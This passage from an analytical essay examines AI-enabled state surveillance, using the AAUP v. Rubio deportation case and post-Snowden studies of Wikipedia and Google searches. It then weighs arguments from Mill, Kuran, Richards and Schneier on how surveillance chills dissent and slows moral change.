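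The evidence that AI chose these people is weak. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a university project that analyses court cases, describes the use of AI to identify students from social media as an allegation, and Privacy International's account relied on press reports. The evidence is much better for a related effort to deport students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests, because officials had to explain it under oath in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by two academic associations. The trial judge's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) describes a process in which people chose whom to target.

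In early March 2025, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office with about 1,000 analysts, to investigate student protesters. They directed him to Canary Mission, a website that lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Some other names came from Betar, another private group, and from senior officials. Hatch knew his superiors would not accept a small team taking six months to work through 5,000 names, so he formed a "Tiger Team" with analysts from units that normally worked on terrorism, cybercrime and trade.

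The analysts looked for violence, obstruction and support for terrorist organisations, but nobody defined "supporting". They wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the people they looked up. The reports went to Andre Watson, a senior immigration official who could refer people to the State Department. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends with Court's Ruling to Come*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Watson testified that he had referred every case he received under the new programme.

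John Armstrong, the State Department's top consular official, reviewed the referrals next. He testified that he had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and that he thought a call to limit military aid to Israel could be grounds for deportation. In one memo, he recommended deporting Rümeysa Öztürk, a student who had co-written an opinion article. He stated in the same memo that immigration officials had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation.

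Mistakes could also grow as a case moved upwards. Watson's letter about Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who led protests at Columbia University, connected him with a protest where people had handed out Hamas leaflets. It contained no evidence that he had handed out any himself. Rubio approved his deportation the next day, and agents arrested him that evening. Three days later, the White House press secretary said Khalil had distributed the leaflets.

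Four sets of officials handled these cases. Watson's review came after the analysts had finished, and it removed nobody. Labour was the main limit on the operation. A language model could have read the public posts of all 5,000 people in hours, and reading everything they wrote in a year would cost at most about $5,000 at the prices calculated earlier. A government could also start with all the foreign students in the country, more than one million people, instead of an outside group's list.

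### The ruling and the appeal

Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had acted deliberately to chill non-citizens' speech. In January 2026 he declared the policy "void" and "illegal" and set it aside, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. He also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court has suspended that part of the order.

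Young did not grant the injunction the associations wanted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*, the associations' lawyers argue that their clients still need one because the government denies that the policy exists, yet says it may use the same powers against non-citizens for their political speech. The government filed its reply on 29 October 2026. As of late November, the appeals court had not set a date for oral argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* case page.

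The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reached the opposite conclusion in an individual case. On 4 December 2026, it ordered the removal of Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident who had protested at Columbia. The board accepted that he had free speech rights but ruled that deporting him for lawful speech did not violate them. ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026) reports that he has appealed to the same federal court that will hear the associations' case, and that the government cannot immediately remove him while his appeal is pending.

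### Americans who watch immigration agents

Citizens have no visa to lose, but the government can withdraw other privileges. A Minnesota woman who had been observing immigration agents stated in a January 2026 court declaration that one of them told her he had identified her by face recognition. Three days after the encounter, she lost her membership of Global Entry and TSA PreCheck, two programmes that let approved travellers pass through airports faster. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

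In a video from Maine the same month, an agent told a woman who was filming him that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security denied that it had a database of domestic terrorists. Even if the agent invented the database, the remark worked as a warning, and the woman had no way to check whether it was true.

### Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

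A government that faces fewer protests does not necessarily last longer. Across countries, dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but this correlation does not establish that repression is the reason. Secure, wealthy governments can afford more surveillance, and a government that expects to fall may also buy a lot of it. Beraja and colleagues explicitly reject the interpretation that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

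There are theoretical reasons to expect some effect. New technology helps a government's opponents organise, but it also helps the police find them. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model this contest mathematically, with the government trying to stop opponents before they mobilise. In their model, better technology can strengthen a dictator's control overall, partly by making many kinds of human rights abuse easier. Xu adds that a ruler who arrests organisers early needs fewer soldiers to put down marches, which may reduce the risk of a coup.

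Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than informants do. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) describes a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce people's trust in one another or their belief in the government's legitimacy. If that holds more widely, a ruler could get the Stasi's deterrent effect with less damage to the government's legitimacy.

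### What frightened people hide

Repression may make rulers less secure than they appear. In *Now Out of Never*, a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear punishment pretend to support the government. He called this *preference falsification*. It misleads both the ruler and their neighbours, who think they are alone in their discontent.

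A small example, adapted from Kuran's, shows why the result can be sudden. Ten people each decide whether to protest by counting how many others are already doing so. One would protest alone. Two would join once there were two protesters, and six others would join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The last would never join. On an ordinary day, one person protests in the square and nobody joins. If a price rise then makes one of the two willing to join a single protester, she does so, and the others follow in turn until nine of the ten are protesting. Someone watching the square the day before could not have seen how close the others were to joining.

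Most East Germans did not expect the revolution either. In a survey Kuran cites, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. On 31 August 1989, Erich Mielke asked his senior Stasi officers whether another uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, and that the Stasi existed to prevent one. The Wall fell ten weeks later. Hidden opinions can explain only part of the Stasi's failure to foresee the revolution, because it had collected plenty of reports of discontent. Officers also had reasons to reassure their minister.

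AI could weaken Kuran's argument by revealing opinions that people don't express in public. Private messages, reading habits and contacts are harder to falsify than a slogan in a shop window. But once people know that software reads their messages, they have a reason to falsify those too. Xu acknowledges that preventive repression could worsen the ruler's information in the long run, which gives the ruler another reason to hide the repression.

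Even complete records would not show how many others must be protesting before a person joins them. She may not know herself until she sees the crowd. But the ruler may not need to know. If the police arrest the one person in the example who would protest alone, no protest follows the price rise, because nobody else will go first. Kuran's argument gives rulers a reason to arrest likely organisers, which Xu's theory predicts they will do. These arrests fail to prevent a protest when a new event makes somebody the rulers were not watching willing to start one.

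### Protests that succeeded under surveillance

Large crowds have overcome extensive surveillance. The Stasi's staff and informants did not prevent the Leipzig march of October 1989. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had a national centre for intercepting phone calls and internet traffic, and it cut off the internet during the student-led protests of July 2024. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, but Hasina still had to flee the country on 5 August.

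Neither government had current AI, and in both cases the outcome depended heavily on whether the security forces would keep fighting the crowds. Better identification would have given the governments more names, but it would not have made more officers willing to shoot. It might have helped much earlier, when the movements were still small enough to stop with a few arrests.

China's 2022 protests came closer to a test of modern surveillance. They spread to several cities in late November, after a fire in an Urumqi apartment building killed ten people and many Chinese blamed the Covid-19 restrictions for trapping them. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests may have hastened the decision, although the virus was already spreading out of control and the restrictions were damaging the economy. Cameras and phone records did not stop people from gathering, and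 the police visits came only afterwards.

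## How being watched changes what people read and say

A government can arrest, deport or warn only a small share of its population. If surveillance has a large effect on intellectual freedom, most of that effect must come from people whom no officer contacts, but who avoid a subject after hearing about an arrest or a leaked programme. Researchers disagree about why people do this and have found it hard to measure how often they do.

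### Fear of the law, fear of exposure and conformity

The oldest explanation is fear of legal punishment. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Supreme Court used the idea of a chilling effect when it struck down broad anti-communist laws, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed it into a theory in 1978. If a law is vague, cautious people avoid anything it might cover, including lawful speech. A teacher who knows that "subversive" pamphlets are illegal, but not which pamphlets count as subversive, may stop handing out pamphlets altogether. On this theory, people should carry on once they are sure that what they are doing is legal.

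Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, extended the idea to surveillance by arguing that people also fear exposure. Someone who looks up explosives for a school essay may worry that the record will leak, or that an official will put her on a list and ask her about it years later. She probably doesn't expect to go on trial, and a clearer law would not reassure her, because she is afraid of the record itself.

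In *Chilling Effects*, the Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2025) offers a different explanation, which he calls conformity theory. He argues that people who know someone is watching move, often without noticing, towards what they take to be the norms of the group they identify with. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026), published as *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he suggested that this tendency evolved because our ancestors were less likely to survive if their group cast them out. In *Book review*, Chen (2026) illustrates the idea with a bus stop. No law requires passengers to queue, but they join the line or board last because the others would scold anyone who pushed in.

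Penney told Hendrix that conformity may make someone more abusive under observation if their group values abuse and trolling. This makes the conformity theory hard to test, since a researcher can explain almost any change afterwards by naming a group whose norms fit it. A fair test would have to identify the group and its norms in advance.

According to Penney, people hold back more when they know someone is observing them, when they are uncertain about the rules or about what will happen to their data, when a threat targets them or their group personally, and when the watcher has power or authority over them. Bostrom's freedom tag combines all four factors. It never stops recording, its wearer can't predict what the software will flag, and an officer with the power to order an arrest can speak to the wearer directly.

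A July 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, applies Penney's factors to AI and argues that their effects add up, but it cites no experiment that tests the factors together. The combined effect might be smaller than the sum, because once one factor has frightened someone into silence, the others can't reduce their speech further.

Chen's main criticism is that the book relies heavily on American cases. This matters because Penney presents conformity as part of human nature, a claim that needs evidence from many kinds of society. In Xinjiang, where phone calls from a sister abroad could lead to detention, fear of punishment may explain most of the silence.

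### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, newspapers drawing on Edward Snowden's documents began to report on PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from Google, Microsoft and other American internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism after these reports. He selected 48 articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

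Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures than before. An average can't distinguish a sudden fall from a decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted an equation of this form:

views = a + b × (month number) + c × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + d × (months since the disclosures)

Here *c* measures the sudden change and *d* measures the change in the trend. With all 48 articles included, monthly views fell at once by about 995,000, or more than 30 per cent of the May total. Wars in Gaza distorted this result by sending large numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months. Without that article, the sudden fall was just under 25 per cent. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month but then began to shrink by about 26,000 a month.

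English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views at the same time. If the same decline affected the terrorism articles, about 10 percentage points of their fall are still unexplained. Penney then fitted the equation to the 30 articles that online raters had judged most sensitive, and to other groups of articles that he thought people would have no reason to avoid.

| Group of articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
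|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive topics | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | −2% | No |
| Most popular articles | Small fall | No |

The comparison with the security agencies is weaker than the last column suggests. Chance could explain their fall of 19 per cent and could not easily explain the fall of 26 per cent, but that does not show that the two falls really differed. The gap was much wider, 25 per cent against 7, after Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the next month's. However, his equation does not account for the time of year, and views may fall in June because many students stop doing homework. The disclosures probably put readers off, but they may have reduced views by closer to a tenth than a third.

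Penney doubted that fear of prosecution could fully explain the fall in page views, because there was no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. This counts against the legal theory, but it doesn't help us choose between exposure and conformity as explanations, because page counts don't show why people stopped reading.

### Google searches in eleven countries

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected weekly figures for 282 search terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Department of Homeland Security's list, some from Google's list of the year's most popular searches, and some from volunteers who suggested embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on a five-point scale for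 how likely it was to cause trouble with the government, a friend or others.

The researchers compared how searches for more and less sensitive terms changed after 6 June. They allowed for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and anything that affected all searches in a given week. Searches for terms more likely than average to cause trouble with the US government fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13. The fall was larger in the United States, at about 3.3 points, than in the other countries.

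When they repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened in June of that year, they found no such fall. School holidays or other summer habits are therefore unlikely to have caused the result. The result also held when they looked only at the five weeks before and after the disclosures, and when they allowed for the amount of news coverage.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Marthews and Tucker describe it as roughly 10 per cent, but two points out of 13 is about 15 per cent. Penney cites an earlier version of their study that found 5 per cent. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody outside the company can convert these figures into a number of searches.

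The terms were also not very sensitive. Those from the government's list had an average rating of 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government, partly because the list included words such as "agriculture". People may avoid risky subjects much more than they avoided these. The study provides little evidence about life under an authoritarian government. Saudi Arabia and China were among the eleven countries, but few people in China used Google.

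Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them in trouble with a friend. Fear of prosecution doesn't easily explain this, because Brazilians, for example, had no reason to think the NSA would prosecute them for an embarrassing search. They might have feared that the record would leak, or they might have become more self-conscious in general.

Total searches and page views can't show who stopped looking up sensitive subjects. A 10 per cent fall could mean that everyone looked them up slightly less often, or that one reader in ten stopped completely. The second would be much worse for intellectual freedom, especially if those readers were the people most likely to write or organise.

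### What writers say they avoid

PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013) reports a survey of more than 520 American writers, taken four months after the first Snowden disclosures. Sixteen per cent had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because they thought the government might be watching, and another 11 per cent had seriously considered it. Twenty-four per cent had avoided certain subjects on the phone or by email. One writer had considered a book on how Americans prepared for nuclear war but dropped the idea, partly for fear of how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look.

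A year later, PEN America surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries. It grouped the countries by their freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group. *Global Chilling* (2015) gives the share of writers who had done, or seriously considered doing, each of the following because they feared government surveillance.

| | Free countries | Partly free | Not free |
|---|---|---|---|
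| Avoided writing or speaking on a topic | 34% | 44% | 61% |
| Avoided topics in calls or emails | 31% | 38% | 68% |
| Cut back on social media | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| Avoided controversial searches or websites | 26% | 18% | 26% |

PEN America concluded that self-censorship in free countries was approaching the level in unfree countries. The figures for searches and social media support this better than those for calls and emails, where writers in unfree countries were more than twice as likely to hold back as writers in free ones. A writer who "seriously considered" avoiding a topic may still have written about it.

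The larger problem is that, as The Intercept (2015) noted, respondents to the international survey selected themselves, and worried writers had more reason to take part. But self-selection could also have made writers seem less worried than they were. Several respondents admitted that the survey itself made them nervous, and the most frightened writers may not have answered at all.

Solove, in a passage that Penney quotes, described why it is hard to establish that surveillance has silenced people. If courts or researchers accept people's word, anyone can claim it, but if they demand proof, hardly anyone can supply it, because the evidence would be something that was never written, such as a book. Traffic figures avoid this problem by measuring behaviour directly, but they don't capture conversations that people decide not to have.

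Some people find other ways to talk. In the 2013 survey, 13 per cent of writers had taken extra steps to hide their digital tracks. One author reported that journalists who covered national security wanted to meet in person instead of talking by phone. Their work continued, but it took longer. A political cartoonist who had assumed the Nixon administration was watching him found it "irritating, but not intimidating", and drew inspiration from it. Counting only the people who fall silent, and not people like him, would overstate the total loss, though he is a poor guide to how a junior civil servant would react.

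### Minority opinions and machine watchers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a reminder of surveillance, which surveys and traffic figures can't, because the researcher decides at random who gets the reminder. In *Under Surveillance*, the communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State group. Some had first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. She asked all the participants how willing they would be to comment on or share the post, and what they thought most Americans believed.

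In Stoycheff's study, a reminder of surveillance made participants who considered it justified less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. This suggests that surveillance can affect even its supporters, who often feel they have nothing to hide. The result fits conformity theory better than the traffic studies do, because Stoycheff measured what participants thought the majority believed, and they moved towards that opinion. But participants only said what they would do, on one issue, and there was little consequence for them if they were wrong.

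None of this research involved AI. In 2013, a reader could tell herself that the NSA collected far too much for anyone to look at her searches. She could not assume that about a language model that reads everything, so the studies of the Snowden disclosures might understate the effect of such a system. On the other hand, people have since had more than a decade to get used to companies and governments holding their data.

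Experiments comparing human and machine watchers come mainly from workplace research, and their results conflict. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved other people, because they expected less negative judgement from a machine. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found the opposite preference. In two of its experiments, participants had to come up with ideas while a person or an AI supposedly monitored and evaluated them. Those in the AI group criticised the monitoring more and performed worse.

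The purpose of the monitoring may explain part of the difference. In another of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, participants imagined working in a call centre and objected less to monitoring by an algorithm when it was meant to help them improve than when it was meant to evaluate them. People may tolerate a machine that gives them information about themselves without grading them.

A system in which a machine flags people to an officer both grades them and exposes them to human judgement. On this evidence, it could inhibit people more than either watcher alone, because they could no longer take comfort in dealing only with a machine or hope that an officer would overlook something. This is a guess based on experiments in which nobody risked arrest. People might instead feel less inhibited because they trust the officer to correct the machine.

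### Secret and advertised surveillance

According to the NSA's slides, PRISM had been collecting data from Google since January 2009. For more than four years, it could hardly have deterred people who did not know about it. Searches changed when newspapers described the programme, though the surveillance was much the same in July 2013 as in May. Marthews and Tucker stress that they measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of surveillance itself.

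A secret surveillance system collects more candid material than a public one, but it does little to deter people from reading and speaking freely until somebody reveals it or its targets notice a pattern. A government that mainly wants to catch spies therefore has good reason to keep its methods secret, but one that wants people to censor themselves has to let them know it is watching.

Some officials and companies openly use surveillance to influence how people behave. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities had blacklisted for failing to repay loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a major intersection, and a large electronic billboard nearby showed it with his name, his identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. Everyone else at the crossing could see what the system could do. The essay also quotes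 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting."

An invented threat may deter people too. An immigration agent in Maine mentioned a database to a woman who was filming him, and he may have made it up. Penney told Hendrix that agents who make such threats are using all four of his factors.

People may stop believing a bluff, however, once they test it. Citizens can joke about a minister and see whether anyone responds, much as Bentham expected prisoners to test their inspector. AI could make the threat more credible because software can respond to every joke, if only with an automatic message. Most people would then receive the same first warning whether the threat was empty or real, so they could no longer tell the difference.

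Public knowledge of surveillance also has disadvantages for a ruler. It gives people a reason to falsify even their private messages, and it leads some to organise against the surveillance. In March 2015, the foundation that runs Wikipedia and eight other organisations sued the NSA, and the foundation's leaders argued publicly that surveillance was stifling the exchange of ideas on the site.

### How long people stay quiet

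The evidence on how long these effects last is poor. Marthews and Tucker's data end less than seven months after the disclosures, and Penney's end 14 months after. Penney saw signs of a lasting effect because views of the terrorism articles were still declining at the end of his data. But that decline appeared only when he left out the Hamas article. With it included, the trend after June 2013 did not differ significantly from the trend before.

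Another problem, raised in The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), is that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones. Some of the apparent decline could therefore be people reading the same articles on their phones. His figures for all of English Wikipedia covered every platform and kept rising, so they aren't a fair comparison for the long-term trend. The move to phones would not explain a sudden fall in a single month.

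*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that public interest in surveillance faded quickly after Snowden's disclosures. It tracked American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014, using data from Bing and other sources. In the week after the disclosures, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75 per cent but were back to normal by the fifth week. The birth of a British prince in July attracted far more searches than the surveillance programme PRISM did, although news coverage of surveillance continued throughout.

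Use of Tor, a tool that hides what people do online, grew by up to 10 per cent, and only for about three weeks. Marthews and Tucker mention that Tor's daily users increased fivefold in the summer and autumn of 2013. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems, because *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* attributes the September surge to cybercriminals misusing the network.

These results conflict less with the Google and Wikipedia studies than they seem to, because a person can stop reading about explosives without ever searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. Avoiding a subject takes no effort or technical skill, so it may outlast people's interest in protecting their privacy. Still, the results weaken the case that one scandal permanently changed how most people use the internet.

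Decades of surveillance may have much longer-lasting effects. The Stasi recruited more informants in some East German districts than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares counties on either side of district borders, where people probably led similar lives apart from the number of informants among them. After reunification, people in the counties with more informants trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

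It is uncertain how far this applies to surveillance by machines. An East German informant was often a colleague or friend, and from 1992 people could read their files and find out who had informed on them. Some of the lost trust may date from that discovery. Surveillance by software involves no such personal betrayal, and in Xu's survey experiment with Chinese students, digital surveillance was less likely than informants to reduce trust. Distrust might also explain the economic losses, if people who distrust their neighbours are less willing to start a business with them.

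### Who holds back most

Surveillance affects some people much more than others, which an average doesn't show. The American writers who answered PEN America's first survey named the Middle East, the military, drug policy and criticism of the government among the subjects they avoided. One thought the chilling effect was strongest for colleagues who wrote about the Middle East. Someone who writes about gardening can accept universal surveillance with little effect on her work.

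This pattern fits Penney's claim that personal threats matter more than general ones. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), he gave more than 1,200 American internet users hypothetical scenarios, including a new law against online bullying, government surveillance and a legal notice addressed to them personally. The personal notice and government surveillance had the greatest effects. Women and younger people were more likely to hold back and less likely to resist or defend themselves. Penney's participants, like Stoycheff's, were predicting their own behaviour.

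Some of Penney's respondents said they would also be more cautious if someone else in their social network received the notice. If people behave that way in practice, an officer who visits one student after a march may also silence friends of hers he has never looked up.

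## What a society loses when unpopular ideas cannot develop in private

Several philosophers and legal scholars have argued that a society relies on its dissenters to find out where it is wrong. If they are right, universal surveillance harms even people with conventional opinions. When a student stops discussing a subject because the police visited her friend, people who have never met her may lose a chance to learn that they are mistaken.

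### Mill's experiments of living

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He started from the premise that people are fallible and that most of their truths are only half-truths. A society therefore needs different opinions, and it needs "experiments of living" because people learn how good a way of life is when somebody tries it. He thought few experimenters would improve on existing practice, but everybody else could learn from those few.

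Mill limited this freedom to conduct that does not harm others, and he thought even an opinion could lose its protection in some circumstances. In his example, a newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not say this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

In *On Liberty*, Mill worried about pressure from neighbours as well as from the government. He wrote that everyone in his time lived "as under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship". People asked what was usual for someone in their position instead of what they would prefer, until they had no preferences of their own. This resembles Penney's conformity theory, though Mill offered no measurements. In an earlier chapter, Mill argued that fear of heresy does the most harm to people who are not heretics, because they never dare to follow an argument to its end.

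Mill, however, wanted dissenters to argue in public, and regretted that so many kept their real opinions to themselves. Defending privacy on Mill's grounds therefore requires the further premise that people often have to work out an unpopular opinion in private before they can defend it in public.

### Reading and thinking unobserved

In the mid-1990s, publishers were planning software that would record each time a customer opened, printed or copied part of an electronic text. In *A Right to Read Anonymously*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (1996) argued that the US Constitution should protect readers from such monitoring. She reasoned that everything people say responds to something they have heard or read, so a law that protects their speech should also protect the reading that led to it.

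She found support in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The post office held back foreign mail that it considered communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The rule didn't forbid anyone to read anything, but the Supreme Court struck it down because having to ask was almost certain to deter people.

Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, applied similar reasoning to thinking and private conversation. His theory of intellectual privacy holds that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds about ideas of every kind, and that surveillance pushes people towards "the mainstream and the boring". The studies of Google searches and Wikipedia views give the second claim some support, but Richards would not wait for better proof. American free speech law already tolerates some harmful speech to avoid silencing valuable speech, and he wants surveillance law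 to err on the side of protecting intellectual freedom too. Someone who thinks terrorism is a greater danger than conformity could accept his evidence and still disagree with that preference.

If software judges what people mean and reports some of them to an officer, everyone it monitors has reason to be careful, even if no officer ever opens their files. Richards quotes the judge Richard Posner, who argued in 2005 that a computer cannot invade privacy because it is not sentient, and that sifting by computer keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. But Posner was describing searches for details such as names and phone numbers.

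Surveillance also gives the watcher power over people who don't know they are being watched. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's home telephone from October 1963 until mid-1965, and acknowledged hiding microphones in his hotel rooms 16 times. It wanted details of his private life that would discredit him. Richards points out that most people have some secret, and that even an honest official who discovers a crime can use the threat of prosecution to influence the offender.

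Cohen (2013) later argued in *What Privacy Is For* that nobody starts out with independent opinions, because family, language and culture shape everyone from birth. In her view, privacy gives people "breathing room" to experiment with these influences and develop some independence from them. Most legal scholars, she wrote, assume that people already have independent opinions and need somewhere to shelter them. If she is right, surveillance could stop people from ever forming the opinions that Richards wants to protect.

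The legal scholar William Simon objects that writers like Richards and Cohen make ordinary social influence seem sinister. He contrasts them with Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities and thought "eyes on the street" helped make them lively. Simon has a point, since a woman walking home at night may feel freer when other people are around. But his objection doesn't fit Cohen's 2013 article well, because she accepts that social influence is unavoidable and wants only to loosen it. The strangers Jacobs described also kept no permanent records and could not order an arrest.

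### The argument from lawbreaking

Protecting only reading and thinking would leave out much of what Mill valued. Two men living together as a couple may be conducting one of Mill's experiments without reading or writing anything, and in many places and periods they would have been committing a crime. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a 2013 reply to Richards by Danielle Citron and David Gray, calls intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" as a basis for policy. It recommends limiting technologies that make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, whatever they record.

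In *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asked readers to imagine that the police had caught every offender in Minnesota, Colorado and Washington since the 1850s. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had made gay relationships effectively illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. Marlinspike doubted that voters would have approved of relationships they had never seen or a drug that nobody had used. He argued that free speech would not have been enough, because experience changes what people want in a way that talk cannot.

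Schneier (2013) took up the argument a month later in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, and he and Penney returned to it in July 2026 in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. In their account, society first considers a practice immoral and bans it, then comes to accept it while it is still illegal, and finally legalises it. They argue that this requires a counterculture to experiment while the ban is in force.

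The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the things a society forbids are harmless or even good.
2. The society will discover this only if some people do them while they are still forbidden.
3. People will do them only if they have a fair chance of escaping punishment.
4. Universal surveillance removes that chance.
5. Therefore, a society under universal surveillance will not discover which of its prohibitions are mistaken.

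Few people would deny the first premise. The third has exceptions, since some American civil rights protesters broke segregation laws openly and expected to be arrested. But they usually had to organise first, and surveillance could have exposed their plans.

The fourth premise holds only if the government acts on what it sees. American states legalised marijuana during years when surveillance was growing, and the police didn't use most of that surveillance to look for people smoking at home. But enforcement can do great damage without being perfect. Suppose 100 small groups each need ten years to build a movement. If the police have a 10 per cent chance of breaking up each group every year, about 35 will survive. If that chance rises to 50 per cent, the chance that any group survives is about 9 per cent. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but contact records could lead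 the police from one group to the next.

The second premise is the weakest. British campaigners against the slave trade relied heavily on lawful petitions, as did the women who won the vote in New Zealand in 1893. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in 1961 as part of a general reform of its criminal code, before the United States had a large gay rights movement. Societies can also learn from one another. The Netherlands had allowed same-sex marriage for 12 years by the time Minnesota legalised it.

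Schneier and Penney therefore go too far when they conclude that social progress becomes impossible to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. More plausibly, firsthand experience of a forbidden practice helps people notice that the ban is mistaken. In that case, universal surveillance would make moral change slower and less common, especially if every country adopted it.

Another difficulty is that secrecy protects harmful conduct as well as harmless experiments. Privacy at home hid gay couples from the police, but it also hid men who beat their wives. Mill's principle allows society to stop the violence while leaving the couples alone, whereas a general right to escape detection would protect the violent men too.

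### Repealing bad laws instead

Repealing a bad law might seem better than hoping that the police fail to enforce it, and leaving it in place is dangerous. Moxie cites an estimate that US federal criminal law fills about 27,000 pages, and notes that it makes possessing a lobster below a certain size a crime. If almost everyone has broken some law and the government can see everything, officials can punish anyone they choose. This is a reason to shorten the criminal code as well as to restrict surveillance.

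Strict enforcement might help to get bad laws repealed, as President Ulysses S. Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address. An English case gives this some support. In 1954 a court sent the journalist Peter Wildeblood to prison for homosexual offences after a highly publicised trial. Later that year the government set up a committee to review the law, and Wildeblood gave evidence to it. In 1957 the committee recommended legalising sex in private between consenting men, and Parliament did so for England and Wales in 1967.

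Schneier (2018) argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920, might still be in force if the police had had modern surveillance. He reasons that they would have found the illegal bars and that people would have had less chance to discuss the ban's harms.

Whether strict enforcement leads to repeal probably depends on who is breaking the law. Millions of voters and many politicians drank during Prohibition, so arresting them all might have ended the ban sooner. Gay men in the 1950s were a small minority whom most voters disapproved of. Strict enforcement is most likely to bring repeal when the offenders are numerous and respectable, so it gives little help to an unpopular minority. A government could also spare influential offenders and punish the rest.

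### Whether openness speeds acceptance

People may accept a hidden practice sooner if they learn how common it is. In 1978 Harvey Milk, an openly gay politician in San Francisco, urged other gay people to come out to their families, friends and colleagues because he thought voters would find it harder to condemn people they knew. Schneier agrees that publicity eventually defeated much of the prejudice against gay people, but argues that they first needed privacy to experiment, build a community and organise.

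The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that social norms depend on people not knowing how often others break them, and that no norm could survive the exposure of every violation. Universal surveillance might then destroy hypocritical rules by showing that almost nobody obeys them.

That could happen only if the public saw the results. In a system like Bostrom's, the officers would learn how common a forbidden practice was, while each citizen could still believe that hardly anyone else did it. Collecting such information doesn't require surveillance. In 1948 the American biologist Alfred Kinsey, who got people to answer his questions by promising confidentiality, estimated that 37 per cent of men had had some sexual experience with another man since adolescence. His sample was unrepresentative and the figure was probably much too high, but many readers learned from it that homosexuality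 was more common than they had thought.

Exposure can also increase hostility. Schneier argues that when people have to witness conduct they dislike, some will demand laws against it. A person who chooses when to come out can start with a sympathetic friend, whereas a surveillance system might expose her first to an employer or a hostile official.

### Brin's transparent society

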